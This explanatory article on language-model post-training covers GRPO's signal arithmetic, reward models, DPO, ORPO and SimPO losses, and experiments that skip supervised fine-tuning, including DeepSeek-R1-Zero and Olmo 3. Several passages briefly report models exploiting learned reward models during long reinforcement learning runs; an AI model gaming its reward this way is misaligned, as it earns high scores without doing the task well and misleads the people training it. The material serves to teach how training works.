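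| Chance that one response succeeds | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | under 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 66.3% | under 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 16.8% | under 0.1% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

With eight responses per prompt, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets no signal from about 92% of its groups, compared with about 17% for a model that succeeds once in five. A batch of 16 prompts therefore contains about one useful prompt for the weaker model and 13 for the stronger one. Larger groups help, but the weaker model would need about 178 responses per prompt to get mixed results as often as the stronger one. These figures also explain the 20% to 80% filter that Lambert describes, since at least 83% of groups within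 that range are mixed.

Success rates drop quickly when a task takes several steps. Suppose a model has to write two valid commands in a row to a software tool. If it formats each command correctly 10% of the time, it completes the task at most 1% of the time. If supervised examples raise the rate for each command to 90%, it formats both correctly 81% of the time, even if it has become no better at choosing the right tool.

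The same limit applies outside GRPO. Imagine that one number $s$ inside the model controls its chance of success, with $p = \sigma(s)$. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, which here is simply $p$. Supervised fine-tuning on a correct response lowers $-\log p$. The average push that each method gives to $s$ is

$$\text{reinforcement learning: } \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{imitation: } \frac{d \log p}{ds} = 1-p$$

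Imitation produces an update 100 times as large as reinforcement learning does at $p = 0.01$, but only twice as large at $p = 0.5$. It makes sense to imitate first because imitation is strongest on responses that the model almost never produces, where reinforcement learning is weakest. A real model is more complicated because its weights affect many prompts at once, so practice on easy prompts can raise the success rate on harder ones.

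A learned reward model will rarely give eight bad responses the same score, but the differences between their scores may be mostly noise. GRPO magnifies small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Eight bad responses with scores between −3.05 and −2.95 produce advantages as large as eight responses spread in the same pattern between −3 and +3, so the model trains as strongly on trivial differences as on real ones.

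In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) looked for the range of starting ability from which reinforcement learning helps. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards into a formula equal to 24. They then ran PPO from many of the checkpoints saved along the way, using a checker for the rewards. Their main test changed a rule so that jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. PPO improved accuracy under the changed rule only from checkpoints that already solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the original rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this to PPO needing a reasonable balance of good and bad rewards.

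The range was lower and less clear when they used GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, where the gains came from checkpoints with starting accuracies of about 32% to 57%. Two checkpoints both started at 32.05%, yet GRPO lowered one's accuracy under the changed rule by about 4 points and raised the other's by about 3. The test had only 234 problems, so these changes amount to ten and seven problems. A useful middle range makes sense given the arithmetic above, but these experiments don't establish its limits.

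### Comparisons worth labelling

Human labelling costs far more than sampling from a model, so wasted comparisons are expensive. If one response to the question about the capital of France repeats the question and the other adds three more quiz questions, a labeller can pick the better of the two, but that choice gives the reward model no example of a good answer. If both seem equally bad, the choice is arbitrary and adds noise to the training data.

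OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labellers to record a tie when two responses were of similar quality, and dropped tied pairs from the training data. A ranking of four responses without ties yields six pairs. If three of the four are equally broken, only three pairs are left, and each compares the working response with a broken one. If all four are equally broken, the labeller's work yields no training data.

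Comparing a good answer with a broken one is useful at first, but the reward model soon has little more to learn from such pairs. In the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of $1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal and less than 0.007 once the chosen response leads by 5 points. Sebastian Raschka notes that if every rejected response is obviously broken, the data contain little about finer distinctions. He gives the example of two correct explanations of gradient descent, one in the two sentences the user asked for and the other a page long. Since both are correct, the comparison isolates the difference in length.

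The best pairs are therefore ones on which labellers agree but the reward model is still unsure. Agreement is limited even among trained labellers. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers asked labellers how much better the chosen response was, then measured how often their reward models picked the same response:

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
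|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

On the closest pairs, the reward models did little better than chance. Those pairs could include two good responses as well as two bad ones, so the figures show the effect of closeness rather than of poor quality. A reward model would have the same difficulty with two failed answers that labellers could barely separate. The researchers also used the ratings in training, by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss. They used a larger margin for pairs that labellers rated further apart, so that clear preferences produced wider gaps in score.

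A pair can lack a good response even when the models are already assistants. Meta's labellers collected safety data by writing prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only one was safe in the remaining 18%. A choice between two unsafe responses can still show which is less harmful, but the reward model has to learn what a safe answer looks like from other pairs.

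Because labellers need plausible candidates, developers usually take most of them from their own fine-tuned models. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT, and also had labellers rank some responses from the PPO models. For Llama 2, each pair came from two variants of the chat model, sampled at different temperatures so that the responses would differ. Meta's researchers had also checked 180 examples by hand and found that the supervised model's responses were often as good as the human-written demonstrations. Once a model is that good, more demonstrations add little, but comparisons can still show which of its responses people prefer. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and went on to collect about 1.4 million comparisons.

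Sampling from a competent model doesn't guarantee useful pairs. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built DPO pairs from the responses of a 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model that answers questions about images. Training on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 81.14 to 75.82. Training raised the average from 81.14 to 82.69 when an AI judge scored each response against a checklist for that question.

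The checklist method kept a pair only if the chosen response met nearly all of the essential criteria, the rejected response fell clearly short on at least one, and their total scores differed by a set margin. If the model never writes a good enough response to a question, that question therefore yields no pairs, much as a group of eight failures provides no training signal in GRPO. The result comes from a single model, with an AI judge instead of human labellers, but it suggests that how developers choose pairs can determine whether preference training helps or harms.

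### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

A test in *Llama 2* shows how badly a reward model can do on data unlike what it was trained on. SteamSHP-XL, an open reward model built on Flan-T5, agreed with people's choices 75.7% of the time on Stanford's preference data, which made up much of its training set. Its agreement fell to 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness data and to 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that drop reflects a change in what people were judging, since a very helpful response can also be harmful.

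If a supervised model wrote most of the responses that labellers compared, then reinforcement learning from that model starts with the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. A plain pretrained model starts with different text, such as a response that turns into a list of quiz questions. Few of the comparisons may have included responses like that, so the reward model's scores for them are close to guesses, and reinforcement learning can exploit any that are too high.

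Reward models also make mistakes on familiar kinds of response. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for a recipe for kleicha, a filled Iraqi pastry. One response wrongly describes it as a kind of porridge. The other gives no recipe and asks the user for more details. People preferred the request for details, but the reward model gave the porridge answer a higher score because it looked more helpful.

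The responses also change during training, so a reward model that works well at the start can become outdated. Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from its latest chat models before each new round of training, explaining that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a newer model's output. Meta also kept comparisons of other models' responses in the training data and saw no harm from them.

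In principle, developers could have people compare a pretrained model's own responses and fit the reward model to those comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues did roughly this when they trained GPT-2 to summarise. On a broad mixture of requests, however, many of the comparisons would be between two failed responses. A supervised model produces responses worth comparing, and the reward model still learns from the same kind of text it will later score.

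The reward model's starting weights seem to matter much less. OpenAI tried three for InstructGPT, including plain GPT-3 and the supervised model, with similar results. Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. If a reward model lacked a fact that the chat model had learned, it couldn't distinguish a true statement from a plausible invention and might reward hallucinations. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, a 2025 study, did the same on a smaller scale, starting its reward model from the supervised weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama.

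Meta's argument is plausible, but the researchers present it as reasoning rather than an experimental result, and InstructGPT fits it poorly. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train language models of up to 175 billion parameters, which presumably knew much more. In preliminary runs, the small reward model produced final models as strong as those trained with a larger one. But labellers may also have missed some invented facts, so their preferences are a weak test of whether the reward model encouraged hallucination.

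The reward model should be less sensitive to its starting point because it only has to judge responses, and it learns from every pair in the data, whoever wrote them. A language model in reinforcement learning has to produce a good response itself before it can learn from it.

### DPO on other models' responses

DPO doesn't sample during training, so it can learn from a good response that the model would never have written. It has a related weakness, which comes from its loss. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and let $\Delta(y)$ be the gap between the log-probabilities that the two models give a response $y$. The loss on one pair is

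$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss depends on how far each response's probability has moved from the reference model's, not on how probable the response is. The two models are identical when training starts, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for each response and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, whether the model often writes such responses or never does.

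Suppose other models wrote both responses, and the reference model gives the chosen one a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −180. Training might lower these to −210 and −250. With $\beta = 0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (-10 + 70) = 6$, and the loss falls to about 0.002, close to its lower limit of zero. Yet the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely. The model has mainly learned to avoid the rejected response, and the loss does not control what it writes instead.

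This matters less when the responses come from the reference model itself. The rejected response is then something the model does write, so making it less likely changes the model's behaviour, and the chosen response is one the model can already produce. Yu and colleagues warn that pairs from other sources can drift from the model's own behaviour. They also add a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response and is meant to stop the model collapsing.

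Preference training can still work despite this mismatch. *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trained Mistral 7B with DPO on pairs of responses that all came from other models. For each of 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 had scored responses from four models. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The RLHF-trained Llama 2 70B scored 6.86.

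Before DPO, Tunstall and colleagues instruction-tuned the model on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 generated. This probably reduced the mismatch between the reference model's writing and the assistant responses in the preference pairs. They also tried DPO without instruction tuning.

### Removing the supervised stage

Experiments that remove instruction tuning, or a similar supervised stage, mostly support keeping it. However, the four described here used models of only 4 to 7 billion parameters, each with one main training setup, and only one combined reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on preferences. Of the other three, one used DPO with AI preferences, one used a mathematics checker, and one used a set of rules for tool use.

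Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, making one pass through the data at each stage. One of their two tests, AlpacaEval, measures how often GPT-4 chooses the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 ± 1.6% |
| Instruction tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7 ± 1.2% |
| Instruction tuning, then imitation of the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5 ± 1.4% |
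| Instruction tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 ± 1.2% |

DPO alone did far worse than anything else in the table. Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without the supervised step, models are "not able to learn at all from feedback". The table can't confirm this because it has no score for Mistral 7B before training. DPO may have greatly improved the pretrained model but still left it well short of an instruction-tuned one. GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the test scores, so the results may favour the kind of responses GPT-4 rates highly.

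The sample outputs show a narrower failure than the scores suggest. When asked what position you are in after overtaking the second person in a race, the model trained with DPO alone gave the correct answer, in the same words as the model trained with both methods. But it then failed to stop, and repeatedly printed the markers that open system, user and assistant turns.

The DPO loss probably explains part of this. The chosen and rejected responses end with the same stop marker, so raising its probability equally in both leaves the loss unchanged. DPO therefore does little to train the model directly to stop, whereas instruction tuning trains it on the marker in every example. Since a few demonstrations can teach formatting, a much smaller supervised stage might have closed a good part of the gap.

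In the table, DPO after instruction tuning raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 points but barely changed the AlpacaEval result, a difference well within the margin of error. These results are weaker than the large gain on both benchmarks that Tunstall and colleagues describe. The finished Zephyr, trained with three passes of DPO instead of one, reached 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing ordinary RLHF. They normally started PPO from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a million instruction examples, and used a reward model fitted to human preference data. When they started from the pretrained model instead, they saw "a severe reduction in language modeling ability", and the resulting policy's responses earned lower rewards than those of the policy that started from the fine-tuned model. Changing the starting weights of the additional network that PPO uses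 to predict a response's final score made no significant difference to the final result of training.

Zheng and colleagues report this as training curves rather than benchmark scores, mainly from runs on a subset of their Chinese data that they stopped once they had seen enough to compare methods. They had also chosen their PPO settings through experiments on a supervised model. A pretrained model might need a different learning rate or a stronger penalty for drift, so the failure shows only that it couldn't replace the supervised model under the same settings, and it might still work under others.

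When a mathematics checker supplied the reward, leaving out the supervised stage lowered scores more outside mathematics than within it. Jin and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen 2.5 7B for 400 steps without a supervised stage. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on worked reasoning examples and then used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The mathematics columns show the average score over 16 attempts at each problem.

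| Qwen 2.5 7B | GPQA (science questions) | Safety | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9 | 74.5 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 52.0 |
| GRPO without a supervised stage | 15.2 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 53.1 |
| Supervised stage only | 32.8 | 70.1 | 15.2 | 19.4 | 50.5 |
| Supervised stage, then DAPO | 33.9 | 72.9 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 58.1 |

GRPO alone raised all three mathematics scores, so the model learned from the rewards. But its safety score fell sharply, and its GPQA score fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A score that low suggests that the model often stopped giving its answer in a form the test could read, rather than that it lost scientific knowledge. Its score on a test of following precise instructions fell only slightly, from 61.4 to 59.0. The two experiments differed in algorithm as well as starting point, so the better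 results in the last row can't be attributed to the supervised stage alone.

The most complete failure came from a model that had already had a good deal of training after pretraining. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents (models that act through software tools) to prefer tools with fewer permissions. They ran GRPO with groups of eight on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, and the average reward quickly fell to near zero and stayed there. When they fine-tuned the model before running GRPO, using 1,994 examples of multi-step tool use generated by a much larger Qwen model, the reward rose steadily to near its maximum.

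Yang and colleagues call the model that failed "raw pretrained", but the "Thinking" in its name means that Alibaba had already trained it to reason at length before answering. They say it failed because it lacked practice with structured tool use, so it struggled to write valid tool calls or sustain a sequence of them. Their reward rules fit this explanation. A run scored 1 for finishing the task with low-permission tools and −1 for turning to a high-permission tool too soon, while a run that did neither usually scored about 0.1, minus small penalties. If none of the eight responses in a group contained a valid call, they would all score close to zero, and GRPO would have little to compare except the penalties.

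Length is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that before they act. The supervised examples may have helped by teaching the model to reason more briefly as well as to use the format. Either way, general post-training had not prepared the model for this setup, and about 2,000 demonstrations were enough to fix that.

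## Starting from something other than an instruction-tuned model

Most experiments that removed the supervised stage put nothing in its place, but developers who skip it in practice usually replace it with a long prompt, a very large reinforcement learning run with a checker, a loss that combines imitation and comparison, or a chat model that someone else has already tuned. Several of these substitutes work, and most of them include some imitation of good responses, either in the method or in the pretraining data.

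### A prompt in place of demonstrations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues turned Anthropic's pretrained models into assistants by prompting them with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations and did not tune them to any test.

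A prompt that long takes up space and computing time in every reply, so the researchers built its effect into the weights, a method they named context distillation. The original model $p_0$ reads the prompt $C$ followed by a piece of ordinary text $X$, such as a passage from the pretraining data. A copy $p_\theta$ reads only the text. Training moves the copy's predictions towards the ones the original made with the prompt in view:

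$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The right-hand side measures the gap between the two sets of predictions and is zero when they match.

Context distillation aims to make the model act as if the prompt were present, which differs from fine-tuning it on the 14 conversations themselves. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on the list teaches it that such lists are common, but doesn't make it likely to begin a new text with 64.

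Contractors preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little. Distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the same conversations, although most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added a short prompt afterwards. That comparison is the closest they came to testing a prompted start against a supervised one, but it isn't a matched test, because instruction tuning normally uses thousands of demonstrations. They left unprompted models out of the human comparisons because such models would rarely keep to the dialogue format or stop in the right place.

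*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then started full RLHF from context-distilled models. The 52-billion-parameter version generated the responses for the first 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the final model about 57% of the time over professional writers whom Anthropic had hired to play the assistant, though the researchers doubt that this figure represents performance on real tasks.

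So RLHF can produce a good assistant with no human demonstrations beyond 14 conversations. Bai and colleagues contrast this with InstructGPT's supervised stage and describe their own fine-tuning as purely reinforcement learning, because they consider context distillation much more like prompting. That is a fair description of the human effort involved, but the distilled model still learns by imitating the prompted model, and it starts RLHF already knowing the dialogue format. They don't report running RLHF on an ordinary supervised model with the same comparison data, so their results can't show whether demonstrations would have helped further.

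DeepMind used both a prompted model and a fine-tuned one as starting points in developing Sparrow, a chatbot that can look up evidence on the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) began with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter pretrained model, and a handwritten prompt. Raters picked the best of several responses and, in separate conversations, tried to make the model break a particular rule. The researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla on the dialogues that raters had preferred and that broke no rule. They describe the fine-tuned model as "a better initial starting point for RL" than the prompted one, and started Sparrow's RL training from it.

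They give no scores to support that judgement, because they don't report the same reinforcement learning run from both starting points. They report several smaller runs that started from plain Chinchilla. With preference rewards alone, people preferred the trained models' responses to the prompted model's much more often, but the trained models also broke more rules. Adding rewards for following the rules, and adversarial questions to the training dialogues, reduced the violations while keeping much of the gain in preference. RLHF therefore worked from a prompted pretrained model, and supervised fine-tuning looks helpful but not necessary.

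The supervised model did not beat the prompted model on every measure. When each model decided whether to search, raters judged 57% of the supervised model's answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported, compared with 70% for the prompted model.

A better prompt might narrow the gap. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes a method that searches a pool of 9,716 example requests, each with an answer from GPT-3.5, and shows an untuned Llama 2 those most similar to the user's request. A model prompted this way could write responses for people to compare. Context distillation as Askell and colleagues define it wouldn't work directly with this method, because it uses one fixed prompt and these examples change with each request.

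### Reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model trained by reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and ran GRPO on problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The reward was computed by rules that gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to the use of markers separating the reasoning from the answer. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for this work because they had seen models exploit them during long reinforcement learning runs.

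Even this run used a fixed prompt, which introduced a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it through before answering, with the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The prompt contained no worked example, but it presented the task as answering a question, and the format reward reinforced the layout.

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it more often rechecked its steps or tried another approach.

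The 15.6% largely explains why no supervised stage was necessary. If the model had solved every training problem with that probability, about 93% of its groups of 16 would have contained at least one correct response. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers the figure, but a model in this range still gives GRPO plenty of correct and incorrect responses to compare. The scale of the run also mattered. At 512 responses per step, the model wrote about 5.3 million responses in training.

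R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which people found hard to read. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretraining data, which is mostly in those two languages. The reward didn't discourage mixing, since a correct answer scored the same in any language. R1-Zero scored 46.6 on IFEval, an automatic test of following precise instructions, while the pretrained model it came from scored 58.6. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same pretrained model with a conventional supervised stage and reinforcement learning, scored 86.1.

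### The cold start in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek therefore began training its released model, DeepSeek-R1, with a small supervised stage, which it calls a cold start. It gathered thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those with correct answers and a readable layout. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results.

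R1-Zero had already solved these problems, so the cold start mainly taught the model how to present its reasoning. The researchers call their motivation "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning written in the first person and in a single language.

The full process had four stages: the cold start, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second supervised stage with about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard in the table below use an AI judge to compare responses to open-ended requests.

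| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (pretrained) | 15.6 | 58.6 | not given | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After the second supervised stage | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (final) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

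Supervised training on a few thousand examples doubled the AlpacaEval score relative to R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then recovered most of the lost mathematics performance, but did little for the other three columns and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score. So the supervised start helped with qualities that a checker doesn't measure. It also had a drawback, because R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.8 to 71.5, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1 to 78.8.

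The large jump in the last row came from the only stage that resembles RLHF. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, where DeepSeek-V3 rather than people judged which was more helpful, and another on responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them. By then the model had already gone through two supervised stages and a long run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek never tried preference rewards directly on the pretrained model, and its researchers consider supervised fine-tuning crucial for tasks such as creative writing, where no reliable reward exists.

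### Which pretrained models can skip the supervised stage

Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek had tried the same approach on smaller pretrained models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they grew longer, and the models did not use the extra reasoning effectively. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a pretrained model works only if the model is large enough.

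Another DeepSeek experiment complicates that conclusion. DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 7.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model can evidently learn this way if its pretraining has prepared it for the subject, which suggests that the starting success rate matters more than size. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) extends the result to a wide range of open pretrained models, with gains in accuracy and response length. It also finds that the outcome depends partly on the model's existing abilities and the difficulty of the problems, and that a conventional supervised stage can limit later reasoning, as DeepSeek had suspected.

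Reinforcement learning can work on a small model without a supervised stage, but if a stronger model is available to write demonstrations, training on those can take less compute and give better results. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. A Qwen model of the same size reached 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone on the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared for R1.

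All of these runs relied on checkers for their rewards. They show that a capable pretrained model can start learning from sparse rewards, but there is no comparable test of the same models with human preferences.

### One stage that imitates and compares

The failure of DPO on an untuned Mistral 7B came partly from its loss, which never directly rewards the model for writing a good response. *ORPO* (2024) adds that reward and drops both the separate supervised stage and the reference model. For a response $y$, let $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the model's average probability per token (the geometric mean). Its odds are

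$$\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The training loss combines ordinary imitation of the chosen response $y_c$ with a term that compares its odds with those of the rejected response $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

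The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the comparison term counts. Suppose the model gives the tokens of the chosen response an average probability of 0.5 and those of the rejected one 0.4. The odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the comparison term is about 0.51 before weighting. If the rejected response falls to 0.25, the ratio becomes 3 and the term drops to 0.29. The imitation term keeps raising the probability of every token in the chosen response, including the end marker, which DPO does little to teach.

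A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way scored 7.32 on MT-Bench, about the same as Zephyr and far above the 4.76 that Tunstall and colleagues got from DPO alone. The training runs differed in other respects, but a combined loss seems to recover most of the benefit of the missing stage. In the ORPO experiments, a reward model also preferred ORPO's responses to those of models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone or with RLHF, and ORPO's margin over DPO grew with model size. AI models judged the responses in all these comparisons, and ORPO learns from a fixed set of pairs without sampling new responses.

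ORPO is therefore poor evidence that a model can do without instruction tuning. It trains the model to imitate the chosen response for every prompt, so all of those responses must be good enough to imitate. ORPO removes only the need for a separate instruction-tuning stage.

*SimPO* (2024) also removes the reference model but keeps the supervised stage. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out its loss, in which $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, $\beta$ a scale and $\gamma$ a margin by which the chosen response should lead:

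$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Unlike the DPO loss, this one depends from the first step on which response the starting model favours. Suppose two responses of 100 tokens have log-probabilities of −200 for the chosen one and −180 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss begins at 1.62; if the two values were swapped, it would begin at 1.04. The loss contains no imitation term, so both probabilities can fall together, as they can in DPO. The model therefore still has to learn to write sensible responses in the supervised stage.

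### Starting from a finished chat model

Many researchers avoid the choice by starting from a chat model that a company has already released. The SimPO experiments included both options. In the "Base" setups, the researchers instruction-tuned a pretrained model on open data before preference training. In the "Instruct" setups, they generated new responses with released chat models and used a reward model to choose the preferred ones. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also applies RLHF to an existing instruction-tuned Llama model.

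The practical gain is large because the model already follows instructions, stops properly and writes plausible candidates. It has usually had far more post-training than an academic group could afford. Its responses are also close to what the finished model will write, which lessens the problem DPO has with text from other models.

When researchers start from a company's already tuned model, its earlier training also affects their results. Companies seldom publish all of the demonstrations and preferences they used, so outside researchers can't tell whether the model learned a behaviour from a new preference dataset or had learned it earlier and the new data brought it back. Comparing a "Base" setup with an "Instruct" setup doesn't isolate the value of a better starting model either, because the Instruct model was trained on different instruction data, and usually on preferences too, and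 its new comparisons use different responses.

A starting model's training history is clearer when one developer carries out every stage. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic first used RLHF to train an assistant on human judgements of helpfulness alone, then trained that assistant for harmlessness. The starting model had already been through preference training, but the researchers knew which preferences it had been trained on and could compare it with models they had trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

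*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports training an intermediate version of its 7-billion-parameter chat model twice, once from the pretrained model and once from a version that had already had supervised training on long reasoning. Starting from the reasoning-trained version raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 60.3 to 65.9, while AlpacaEval barely changed, from 27.0 to 27.1. The benefits of earlier training can evidently carry over to a model that no longer writes out long reasoning, though mostly in the subjects that training covered.

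The stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo chat model show that a later stage can also undo part of what it inherits:

| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 12.7 | 42.2 |
| After DPO | 35.2 | 69.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 59.8 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the mathematics score but erased about a third of the AlpacaEval gain from DPO. In separate tests on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the researchers compared DPO and supervised checkpoints as starting points for reinforcement learning. Which one did better depended on the benchmark, but they preferred the DPO checkpoint overall. A group that starts from someone else's chat model will find effects like these hard to trace because it has no scores or weights from the intermediate stages.

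### Instructions in the pretraining data

There is similar uncertainty about models that have had no post-training. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same objective, so a pretraining corpus that contains instructions with good answers provides some instruction tuning. Developers now add such material on purpose in midtraining, a stage that uses a smaller set of selected data after the model has trained on most of the general text.

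*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an early open example, a specialised mixture that the Allen Institute introduced late in pretraining and that improved its models on many benchmarks. The successor model has an itemised record of its midtraining data, which came to about 100 billion tokens after 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining:

| Material in Olmo 3's midtraining | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
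| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 billion | 32% |
| Code | 20.0 billion | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 billion | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | 14% |
| Worked reasoning, much of it from other models | 8.3 billion | 8% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 billion | 6% |

The last row consists of Flan data and the supervised examples from Tülu 3, the institute's earlier assistant. It has about 16 million documents, over a thousand times the number of demonstrations OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Its 6 billion tokens are only about 0.1% of pretraining, but they come near the end, when the model is close to its final weights.

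The researchers included instruction and reasoning data to prepare the model for later training, and they tested whether it did. They tried each candidate dataset in a short run that mixed 5 billion of its tokens with 5 billion from the web, then combined the promising ones in full midtraining runs. They instruction-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains persisted. The published pretrained model was therefore selected partly for how well it responds to supervised fine-tuning.

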